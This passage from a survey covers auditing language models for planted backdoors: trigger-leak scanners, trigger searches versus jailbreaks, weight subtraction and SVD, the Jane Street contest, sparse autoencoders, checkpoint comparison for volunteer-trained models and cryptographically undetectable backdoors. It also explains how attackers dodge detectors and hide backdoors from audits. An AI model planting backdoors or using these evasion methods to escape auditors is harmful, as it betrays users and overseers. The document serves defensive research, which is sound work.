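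The result depends much more on whether the scanner can detect the type of backdoor. If it always misses one type, a clean scan leaves the risk of that type at 5%. If half of the plausible backdoors are like the insult and the scanner misses all the others, the overall risk after a clean scan is about 2.9%. Nobody knows the real proportion for a volunteer-trained model, and an attacker who has read the paper would choose a type the scanner misses.

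The evidence for insecure code is weaker. One miss in six models is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 58%. All six models also had the same trigger and payload and came from only two model families.

### When the training text does not leak

The scanner can only test strings that the model has leaked. Microsoft's models were favourable test cases because half of the examples in the final stage of training, which planted the backdoors, contained the trigger. For the insult models, this stage used about 2,600 examples. The share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 54% in Phi-4-mini to 95% in a Phi-4 reasoning model.

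Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a different backdoor would leak in the same way. They had trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They took 512 free samples of up to 30 tokens each and had another AI model label them. Only one sample was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession.

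About 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses on the same subject. If the samples had mirrored this mixture, roughly 50 of the 512 would have been about Harry Potter or something similar. The result casts doubt on the scanner's first step but does not test the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one model with one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft used 510 settings. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so even a large leak of training data might not have contained a recurring string.

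Detection also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied the intensity of training on poisoned data and ran existing detectors on the resulting models. Detectors that did well on standard test models did significantly worse when the training had been gentler or more aggressive than usual. They tested earlier detectors, not Microsoft's, but their finding casts doubt on any detection rate measured at a single intensity. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the model and the fine-tuning technique, but trained every backdoor until the model had learned it thoroughly.

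Nobody in these studies scanned a model that was backdoored through a volunteer's weight updates, so we can only infer how such a model would behave. A contributor might train a copy of the model on private poisoned text and upload the difference. That upload could carry memorised examples, because it comes from the same kind of training as Microsoft's test models. But the run would average it with honest uploads and then continue training on other text, which would probably weaken the memorisation. The backdoor might weaken too, and a contributor who kept reinforcing it would also reinforce the memorised examples.

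A contributor who changed the weights directly, without using examples, might leave no text to leak, and the scanner would then have no correct candidate to score. If the contributor had calculated the change by training a private copy on poisoned examples, some of them might still leak. BAIT might also find a fixed payload in a directly edited model, but Shen and colleagues derived their bound for models trained on poisoned text, so it offers no assurance here.

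A smaller difficulty is that a model that has had only its original training may never have seen the chat format that the scanner uses to provoke a leak. This need not stop the scan, since Bullwinkel and colleagues detected one backdoored model by supplying only the start-of-text marker. Researchers could settle the larger question by planting backdoors through uploads in a small simulated run and scanning the finished models. Until someone does, a clean scan of a volunteer-trained model deserves less confidence than the 0.6% figure would justify.

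### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A trigger search can also produce false positives. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and many ordinary models have jailbreaks that nobody planted. A search for strings that cause harmful replies will find those too.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an auditor could find the trigger that was actually planted. Its collection contains about 800 backdoored models, each with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The payloads include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe and adopting a very negative tone. The triggers are single words such as "pls", phrases such as "the year is 2027", topics or writing styles.

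The auditor in this test can read the weights but has no training data or reference model, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Unlike Microsoft's auditor, they know which behaviour they are worried about. That assumption is reasonable for someone checking whether a model will help with weapons, but a volunteer's payload could be something the auditor never considered.

The team tried gradient-based searches, including a jailbreaking method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with a five-token string and uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the reply more likely to begin "Sure, here is". It tests a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats up to 300 times. The three gradient-based methods that Hughes and colleagues tested never recovered a planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

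A simpler method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, inserted each entry into about 150 prompts and ranked the entries by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger that switched off refusals worked on 97% of prompts. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the method because the backdoor barely worked. For instance, the negative-tone payload appeared on only 5% of triggered prompts in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B.

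These results show that the auditor can often recognise the trigger once it is on the list, but not how to get it there. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a particular one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about 19 million prompts, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. A complete list of phrases several tokens long would be too large to test. The team also inserted every candidate at the position used in training, which a real auditor would not know.

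Even a complete list of candidates would not identify the planted trigger if many other strings also worked. In one set of Llama-3.1-8B tests, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers on at least 53% of prompts. In a Qwen classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, 344 other candidates ranked above the real trigger.

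Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. An auditor could reasonably reject it, but careless safety training could also make a model easy to jailbreak, so the finding does not establish that anyone planted a backdoor. They also found that some backdoored models differed from a matched clean model by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The auditor in their scenario has no clean model for this comparison.

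They then looked for an internal difference between triggers and jailbreaks. For each candidate they calculated σ₁, a measure of how strongly small changes to the input alter the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. They divided it by the value for the same prompt without the candidate:

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Planted triggers tended to reduce this ratio more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less and a success rate of at least 30% removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. However, the paper gives the ratio cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results. The cut-off should be set in advance and tested on new models before an auditor relies on it.

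### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger that consists of an idea is harder for these methods to find, but related ideas that an auditor can find may also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various names for Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, so an auditor would not need to guess the right politician. Another group of models responded to mentions of Elon Musk with negative comments about him, without any special word or phrase in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack in their collection to detect, because the auditor has to suspect the right person.

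In an August 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to the idea that triggers it. They calculated a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload on ordinary prompts, then compared that change with the features a sparse autoencoder had found in the model. They hoped the closest features would describe the trigger.

The search worked on three deliberately simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. The triggers were fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. In the third case, one researcher built the backdoor and another, who knew only the fixed reply, identified the trigger. The search first turned up features for astrology and divine guidance, and the second researcher confirmed the combination by writing prompts that included different features.

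These models' replies helped somewhat, since one mentioned fruit and another mentioned pseudoscience. But the method still worked on the fruit backdoor when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

The method failed on behaviours closer to what a model might learn in practice. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover the peanut connection from the banana warning. They found activation changes that produced the warning, but the matching features had nothing to do with peanuts. They had similar trouble with an unmodified Llama model when they tried to recover the idea of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos".

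## Inspecting weights and internal activations

White-box access lets an auditor study a model's weights and activations as well as the text it produces. Microsoft's scanner makes limited use of this access when it checks whether a candidate trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another. A more direct approach is to compare the suspect model with a clean one and examine the differences. How well this works depends mostly on whether the auditor has a clean model to compare against.

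### Subtracting a clean model

Fine-tuning usually starts from a public model. An auditor who suspects that someone planted a backdoor during fine-tuning can download the original and subtract its weights:

D = W_suspect − W_clean

Each W is a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one list of activations, x, into another, Wx. D is zero wherever fine-tuning did not change a matrix, so the subtraction shows which parts of the model changed. But the changed parts contain millions of small differences, which nobody can interpret by reading them.

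Singular value decomposition, or SVD, sorts those differences into patterns, with the strongest first:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, the first term adds σ₁ × (v₁ · x) × u₁ to the output. So v₁ is the input direction that the change responds to most, u₁ is the direction it adds to the output, and σ₁ is its strength. If fine-tuning taught the model one narrow behavior, the first term or two may account for most of D.

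To put v₁ into words, the auditor compares it with the model's internal representation of every token in the vocabulary and lists the closest matches. If the changed layer detects a trigger word, that word should be near the top of the list.

The auditor can also exaggerate the change by a factor α and see what the model writes:

W(α) = W_clean + α × D

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values amplify whatever fine-tuning added. Suppose an ordinary prompt matches v₁ a fifth as well as the trigger does. With α = 5, that prompt pushes the model towards the payload as strongly as the trigger does with α = 1, so the payload may appear without the trigger. In a real model the effect passes through many layers and is less predictable, and a large enough α makes the output meaningless.

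### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find planted backdoors. It supplied a warm-up model with 7 billion weights and three large models with 671 billion weights each. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by two entrants, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to plant the backdoors in the three large models.

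Entrants could download the weights of every model. Few people own hardware that can run a 671-billion-weight model, but Jane Street also provided an online service that returned the large models' replies and activations. The warm-up model was a modified version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the large models were modified versions of DeepSeek-V3. Both originals are public, so every entrant could use the unmodified versions for comparison.

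*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people took part in the contest. Kruger and another entrant, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relay the statement Jane Street published afterward. According to that statement, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3. Jane Street did not disclose the triggers for those two models.

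The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of π, and its payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* found the payload first. Its subtraction showed changes only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It amplified those changes and had the model write from a blank chat. As α increased, the output went from ordinary assistant replies to "one point six one eight", followed by more digits of the golden ratio. By α = 10 the output was mostly gibberish, although phrases such as "one point" still appeared.

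They confirmed the payload with a method that used only the two models' next-token probabilities. At each step they kept the tokens that the suspect model favoured more strongly than the original did. After about 100 tokens, several of the texts also contained the golden ratio.

Knowing the payload made the trigger search much easier. The pair used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which had found only jailbreaks when Hughes and colleagues ran it without a known payload. With the golden ratio as the target, it quickly produced working strings such as "(pi extraordinarily". None of the strings they list is the official trigger, but *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* adds that, according to Jane Street, the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to general mentions of "pi".

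Model 1's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which fixed rules decide which cells of a grid live or die at each step. The prompt drew the board with full stops and capital Os, and the model worked through the cells and returned the next board. Kruger says Jane Street named SVD, followed by a comparison with the vocabulary, as one of the three winning approaches.

Kruger had used that approach himself. The right tokens, the full stop and the letter O, appeared often in his results, but he mistakenly discarded them as common tokens that would turn up anyway and pursued more readable candidates, including "October".

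He now thinks amplification would have exposed the Game of Life clearly, but *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* makes that doubtful. Although the method worked neatly on the warm-up, it gave no clear answer when the paper used a rented cloud machine to amplify all the changed parts of the large models, which were in the attention layers this time. The models produced encyclopaedia-like text in various languages, and the paper could not determine whether it came from a backdoor, an ordinary quirk or the amplification itself.

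### Convincing solutions that were wrong

On 23 March 2026, Kruger posted solutions to all three large models. All three were wrong, though his evidence looked strong. For model 1, he proposed the trigger "Current date: October 2025". With that line in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months of 2025 and October of other years did not have this effect.

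For model 2, his SVD had picked out readable English words, including "Edward" and "Earth". He tested combinations of them, found that "You are Edward Earth" produced the same compliance, and repeated the result in 50 further tests. He had also seen this compliance in model 3, with the line "You are The Dormant One". Another entrant congratulated him on solving the challenge.

After Jane Street published the answers, Kruger concluded that he had found a tendency to play along with whatever role a prompt suggests. He blamed the lack of proper controls, which are tests of how often the same thing happens when no backdoor is involved. Jane Street's statement lists similar false leads. Many entrants noticed that "hello claude" made the models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but this is a known behaviour of DeepSeek's models. Others reported the results of jailbreaks or German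 text from model 3.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an even more tempting false lead. When asked for a function that checks a user's login, model 1 normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords (scrambled versions that are safer to store). After the line "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain passwords instead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 didn't, and neither did 2025 without the colon.

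This looks very much like the year backdoor from the sleeper-agent research. However, "Hello." also led to plain passwords, while "bananas" did not. The effect was repeatable and unrelated to the Game of Life.

The same entrant found that model 2 answered in an unusual format when a request for a haiku appeared inside a fake software command. Requests about spring or the ocean produced the format, but requests about autumn or Berlin did not. The entrant then sent the same prompt to model 1 and got the same format. This undermined the lead, because a trigger unique to model 2 should not have worked on model 1.

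Comparing models removes many false leads, but it isn't enough on its own. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* names the endless repetition of "ODE" as model 1's suspected payload and reports a string that produced it. The search found no strings that reliably produced the suspected payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when used to force one model's suspected payload out of another. Even so, the paper's answer for model 1 was wrong.

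These controls suggest that the pair found real differences between the models. Fine-tuning has side effects, however, so a real difference may not be one the attacker intended. SVD misled them in a similar way. In several layers of model 1, it turned up words about clean energy and the climate, a coherent theme with no apparent connection to the planted backdoor.

An auditor would usually be worse off than these entrants, who knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare each one with its clean original. Even so, about 100 people failed to solve two of the four backdoors. The contest doesn't provide a detection rate, because entrants never had to decide whether a model had a backdoor. It suggests that an auditor should treat an unexplained difference as a reason for further tests, and should run the same tests on a clean model before calling the difference a backdoor.

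### Training a stand-in reference

Subtraction requires the exact model the suspect came from. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in 2026, relaxes that requirement. The auditor takes a different clean public model, the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts do not contain the trigger, the anchor should learn the suspect's normal processing without learning the backdoor. The trained anchor then serves as the reference model.

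The training uses about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For each prompt x and each layer l, it reduces the squared distance between the two models' activations:

loss = average over x of Σ over l of ‖h_l(reference, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖²

Here h_l is the list of activations at layer l for the last token of the prompt. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The reference does not receive the suspect's replies, and nobody has to label prompts as good or bad.

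The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations still differ. One score adds up the difference in direction across layers:

s(x) = Σ over l of [1 − cos(h_l(reference, x), h_l(suspect, x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a score near zero means the models process the prompt similarly. To make scores comparable, Haselhorst and colleagues subtract the average score for harmless prompts and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, measures how unusual the mismatch is.

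Researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a subject such as education policy or the death of a parent. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that contained the trigger scored about 204. Prompts about the books without the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor scored about 6, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored between 2.7 and 5. These related prompts did not activate the backdoor, but they could have led an auditor towards it.

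Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the model has to do extra work to tell the trigger from similar prompts, and that the reference never learned to do that work. The method also recovered parts of a trigger with two conditions. One model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user claimed to have a federal job and asked for a view on policy. Groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer both scored around 3, even though neither condition alone reliably activated the backdoor.

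The method is less helpful when the trigger is a meaningless code word, because such a word has no related subjects that an auditor might come across. Two of the test models had jailbreak backdoors of this kind, triggered by a secret string at the end of the prompt. The highest-scoring groups contained requests for help with topics such as cyberattacks and explosives, which hinted at the payload but did not reveal the string. Even that clue is ambiguous, since two clean models with different safety training would also differ on harmful requests. The backdoors were also unusually strong. *Competition Report* (2024), which describes how the organisers of an earlier contest made these models, gives a poisoning rate of 25%.

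Haselhorst and colleagues measure ranking quality with a score that reaches 1 when the most relevant groups come first. For the Harry Potter model, the score for the top ten groups was 0.74, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. They do not report precision, the share of flagged groups that relate to the backdoor.

Their figures do set an upper limit on precision. They counted only three of the 518 groups as relevant to the Harry Potter backdoor, so precision is at most 30% for the top ten groups and 12% for the top 5%, or 26 groups. A clean model also has a top 5%, so a group's place in it is not evidence of a backdoor. The auditor has to find a pattern among the top groups and then test it.

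The prompts may also have made detection easier. An AI model wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups by hand on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such subjects. A collection assembled by someone who didn't know about the backdoors would be a fairer test.

The method can also build on the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 free samples from the Harry Potter model, the only one about the backdoor's subject ranked second. The first and third samples were meaningless numbers, so a person still had to read the list.

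An attacker who knows about the method can try to train a backdoor that avoids it. The paper reports that this damages the backdoor, but in one version it still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a prompt several times. The paper tests this only on the Harry Potter model and calls the analysis preliminary.

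The results also depend on the choice of anchor. Most tests used an anchor from the same family as the suspect. When the team used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the score for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. For one of the two, the top ten groups by cosine score no longer included any relevant ones. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so nobody yet knows how the method performs on a model the size of Covenant-72B.

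### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations to predict a property of what the model is doing. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Researchers fit those numbers to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, hoping that a backdoored model processes its trigger in a similar way to how it processes deception.

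*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* tested a probe of this type, which Anthropic had developed for sleeper agents. Harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The paper suggests this was probably because the contest's backdoors did not create a general state of misbehaviour for the probe to detect. A probe that reacts to anything unusual would raise too many false alarms. Even an accurate probe needs the trigger to be in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to finding a secret string in an audit.

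A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, x, from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each h is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each feature. One feature might respond to French text and another to computer code. If a backdoor had a feature of its own, an auditor could in principle find it and switch it off.

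In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues looked for such features in Gaperon-8B and a smaller version with 1 billion weights. Both models switch to French after one Latin trigger and to German after another. They acquired these backdoors during their original training, so they are closer to a volunteer-trained model than most test cases, which were finished, clean models before their backdoors were added.

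The team compared activations from prompts containing the trigger with activations from two controls, ordinary translation requests and a sample of normal training text. The translation requests rule out features that respond to language switching in general. The team rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls.

They then tested whether the best features controlled the backdoor. In ablation, they set a feature's activity to zero and checked whether the trigger still worked. In steering, they added the feature's direction to prompts without the trigger and checked whether the language changed.

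In the 8B model, one feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score. But steering with it changed the language only 1% of the time, and ablating it did not weaken the backdoor at all.

Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, were far more useful. At layer 15, ablating a selected set of these features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%. Steering with a feature from the same autoencoder switched 89% of untriggered prompts to French. For German, ablation cut the rate from 92% to zero, but steering at that layer had almost no effect. Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference to German making up less than 1% of the training data. It may also be easier to switch a behaviour off than to produce it.

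The choice of layer also mattered. In layer 31, near the end of the network, the best French features mostly reflected an output language that was already determined. Ablating them left the rate of French slightly higher.

The analysts knew both triggers, which let them use triggered prompts to decide which features to examine. It also let them train the autoencoders for their strongest results on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. With the original mixture, in which the share was about 0.02%, the best layer-15 ablation for French lowered the rate by 38 percentage points instead of 79.

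They also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Some features could still switch the model's output on clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But these autoencoders rebuilt the activations so imperfectly that the triggers mostly stopped working before the team removed any features, which made the ablation test invalid. The team also still used triggered prompts to choose the features. Without those prompts, a real auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no reason to suspect one for French, since a bilingual model should have one anyway.

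Antoun and colleagues could not get reliable sparse autoencoders for the 24-billion-weight Gaperon model. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem most useful for learning how a suspected trigger works after an auditor has found it by another method, and they add little when the auditor has no suspected trigger to start from.

### Using checkpoints as references

A model trained from scratch by volunteers has no clean version to compare it with. Subtracting its random starting weights would leave everything the model had learned, making any backdoor hard to pick out. Saved checkpoints might serve as a substitute for the clean version. None of the studies above tried this on a volunteer run, so what follows is inferred from their results and from how these runs combine contributions.

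If an auditor subtracts one checkpoint of Covenant-72B from the next, the difference contains every contributor's uploads from the rounds in between. SVD can find the strongest directions in that difference, but those would probably reflect what the honest contributors had all learned from ordinary text.

A simple model gives an idea of the dilution. Suppose that, in the attacker's chosen direction, honest uploads vary randomly by a typical amount n, and the attacker adds a change of size s. In the attacker's own upload, the change stands out by a ratio of s/n. After averaging over R contributors and adding up T rounds, the ratio becomes:

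one change in a single round: (s/n) / √(R × T)

the same change in every round: (s/n) × √(T/R)

With 17 contributors and 100 rounds between checkpoints, a single change would be about 41 times harder to see than in the original upload. A change repeated in every round would be about 2.4 times easier to see, because it accumulates faster than random variation does. These figures leave out what honest contributors learn in common, which also accumulates, so the real comparison would be harder than they imply.

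Agora might be a better case. Its machines averaged each weight once every 400 steps and Pluralis saved a checkpoint every 500, so little averaging took place between checkpoints. By the same formula, a single change is about four times harder to see with sixteen machines on a stage. Each contributor held only one stage, about four layers on average, so an auditor could look for intervals when only one stage changed unusually, although a stage trained by honest contributors might do that too.

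Checkpoints could also serve as anchors for activation-matched fine-tuning. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor, the related prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A similar jump between two checkpoints might show when a backdoor appeared, and perhaps what subject it concerned. But the researchers started from a finished model and taught it little except the backdoor. In a volunteer run, the model also learns other things between each checkpoint and the next, and newly learned subjects would produce mismatches too.

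The auditor also has to choose which checkpoint to trust. If it was saved after the attack, it would already contain the backdoor, and the comparison could miss it. A checkpoint saved before any outsider joined, such as one from Agora's first 5,000 steps, would be a poor match for the finished model, and the weak results with a Llama anchor suggest that a poor match makes the comparison less effective. An auditor could compare the finished model with several checkpoints and look for a subject that stands out against the early ones but not the late ones, but much ordinary learning would produce the same pattern.

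Individual uploads would be much better evidence than checkpoints. An auditor could compare each upload with the others from the same round, before averaging diluted it, using the honest majority as the reference. The organisers would have to store the uploads during the run, because nobody can recover them from the finished weights. The comparison works only if a malicious change looks different from an honest one, and cryptographers have designed some backdoors so that no efficient inspection of the weights can find a difference.

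## Backdoors that cryptography makes undetectable

When a search finds no backdoor, a better search might still find one. Cryptographers try to show that no practical search would work, including those nobody has invented yet. They do this by proving that anyone who could efficiently detect a particular kind of backdoor could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard for any computer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor and the first constructions that meet them.

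"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or rejects applications. The firm secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications. To do this, it needs two procedures: one that produces the model together with a secret key, and one that uses the key to turn an input into a very similar input that gets a different answer. The small change is the trigger, and the changed answer is the payload. Most work in this field concerns classifiers of this kind.

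### Undetectability as a game

The definition describes a game between a challenger, who prepares a model, and an auditor, who tests it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, set it out in three steps:

1. The challenger tosses a coin in secret and prepares a clean model for heads or a backdoored one for tails.
2. The challenger gives the model to the auditor, who knows how the attack works but not the secret key.
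3. The auditor runs a test and declares the model clean or backdoored.

An auditor who guesses is right half the time. The advantage measures how much better a test does:

advantage = |2 × (probability of a correct verdict) − 1|

Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. For any test that beats guessing, the advantage also equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85. A test with no advantage flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so its result does not change the odds that a model has a backdoor.

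Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which works like the length of a key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every fixed power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not. At n = 128, they are about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and 6 × 10⁻⁵.

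This definition covers models of ever-increasing size, so an auditor cannot use it to determine how large n has to be before a backdoor in a particular model is safe from detection. Designers have to estimate that from the best known attacks on the underlying problem.

The definition also depends on how the clean models are trained. Every proof specifies an honest training procedure and shows that the backdoored model looks like a model that procedure would produce. If honest developers train differently, the proof does not apply to their models. Much of the disagreement about newer constructions is over whether their clean models are realistic.

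Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the auditor's access. A backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access, because an auditor who has the weights can run the model on any input.

The definition so far limits the auditor's computing time, so its guarantee is computational. The weights may still contain a pattern that an auditor could find by trying every possible key. Statistical undetectability removes this limit by requiring the clean and backdoored models to have nearly the same probability distribution, so that even unlimited computing could not reliably tell them apart. Total variation distance measures how close the two distributions are, and it equals the largest advantage any test could achieve, however long it runs.

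### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues is easiest to understand through a simpler version that uses a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. An extra circuit counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks that the count is even or odd, as that group's secret bit requires. If all n groups pass, the circuit overrides the model's answer.

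An input the attacker has not prepared passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary testing would almost never set off the backdoor. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. However, the secret bits are in the weights, so an auditor can read them and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature solves that problem with two keys. The attacker uses a secret signing key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone with the verification key, which can be public, can check whether a signature matches a message. Someone who has only the verification key cannot produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that these functions exist.

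The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a bit y for the answer they want, and a space σ for a signature. The backdoored model then follows this rule:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), give the answer y.
- Otherwise, give the original model's answer.

Suppose an auditor with black-box access had a test that could tell this model from the original. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the test would have to send such an input. Anyone could then forge a signature by building the backdoored model with the public verification key, running the test on it and checking each query for a valid signature. If the test had an advantage of 0.01, the forgery would succeed at least 1% of the time. A secure signature scheme rules this out, so no such test exists.

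A trigger search that uses the weights fails for the same reason. The weights contain only the verification key, so a method that used them to find a triggered input would also forge a signature. This applies to gradient-based searches and to any such search invented later. Someone who intercepts a triggered input also cannot reuse its signature on a different input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

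But the backdoor itself is visible to an auditor with white-box access. The network has to contain a circuit that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it. An auditor who recognises the circuit can reject the model without finding a trigger.

An attacker might try to make the circuit less conspicuous. The paper gives a version based on lattice problems that takes only four layers and looks more like a trained network, but it does not prove that this version is undetectable. This version also uses sine functions between layers, which would stand out in most language models. The attacker can also design the circuit to survive further gradient descent.

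### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor from an auditor who reads every weight by using models in which some weights are supposed to be random. An honest developer draws these weights from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and never trains them. The attacker draws them from a different distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the Gaussian, then does the rest of the training honestly.

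Their main example is a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has a random list of weights g and a random shift b. For an input x, it computes:

feature = cos(2π × (g · x + b))

The developer then trains a second set of weights, which adds up the features. The sign of the total determines whether the answer is yes or no.

The attacker chooses a secret key k, a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and draws each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input shifts the angle inside the cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the feature's sign. For instance, if g · x + b is 0.1, the feature is about 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding the key changes the sum to 3.6 and the feature to about −0.81. Every feature flips this way, so the total flips too, which reliably changes the answer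 as long as the total was not almost zero to begin with.

The attacker's weights fall into narrow, evenly spaced bands in the direction of the key, so the distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has 100 non-zero entries, the construction gives it a length of 20 and the bands are 1/20 apart, which is fine detail on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Singular value decomposition, which helped some entrants in the Jane Street contest, finds directions in which the weights vary unusually. It would not help here, because the overall spread in the key's direction is almost the same as in other directions, and only someone who already knew the key's direction would see the bands.

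Detecting the bands is a form of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. The proof shows that any efficient test for the backdoor could be used to solve CLWE. Given a set of weight lists that might be either Gaussian or banded, one could run the honest training procedure on top of them and apply the test to the finished model. The result would show which kind of weights they were.

CLWE is in turn at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is hard in the worst case, even for a quantum computer. This assumption is well studied, since new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on similar ones.

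The guarantee holds even if the auditor receives the training data and the random numbers that the developer claims to have used. It would not hold if the auditor could regenerate the weights from a seed that somebody else had chosen, because the attacker could not then influence the random draw. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker adds the trigger to it can subtract one from the other to get the key, and then use the backdoor themselves.

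It is less clear how much the key helps its holder. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their trigger changes the input far less than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, meaning the small changes that fool a model without any backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reply that the 2022 paper never analysed what someone without the key could achieve, and that such a person can efficiently do better than the key holder. If they are right, the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no advantage over someone without the key. An auditor would then have more reason to worry about the model's general vulnerability to small input changes than about the backdoor.

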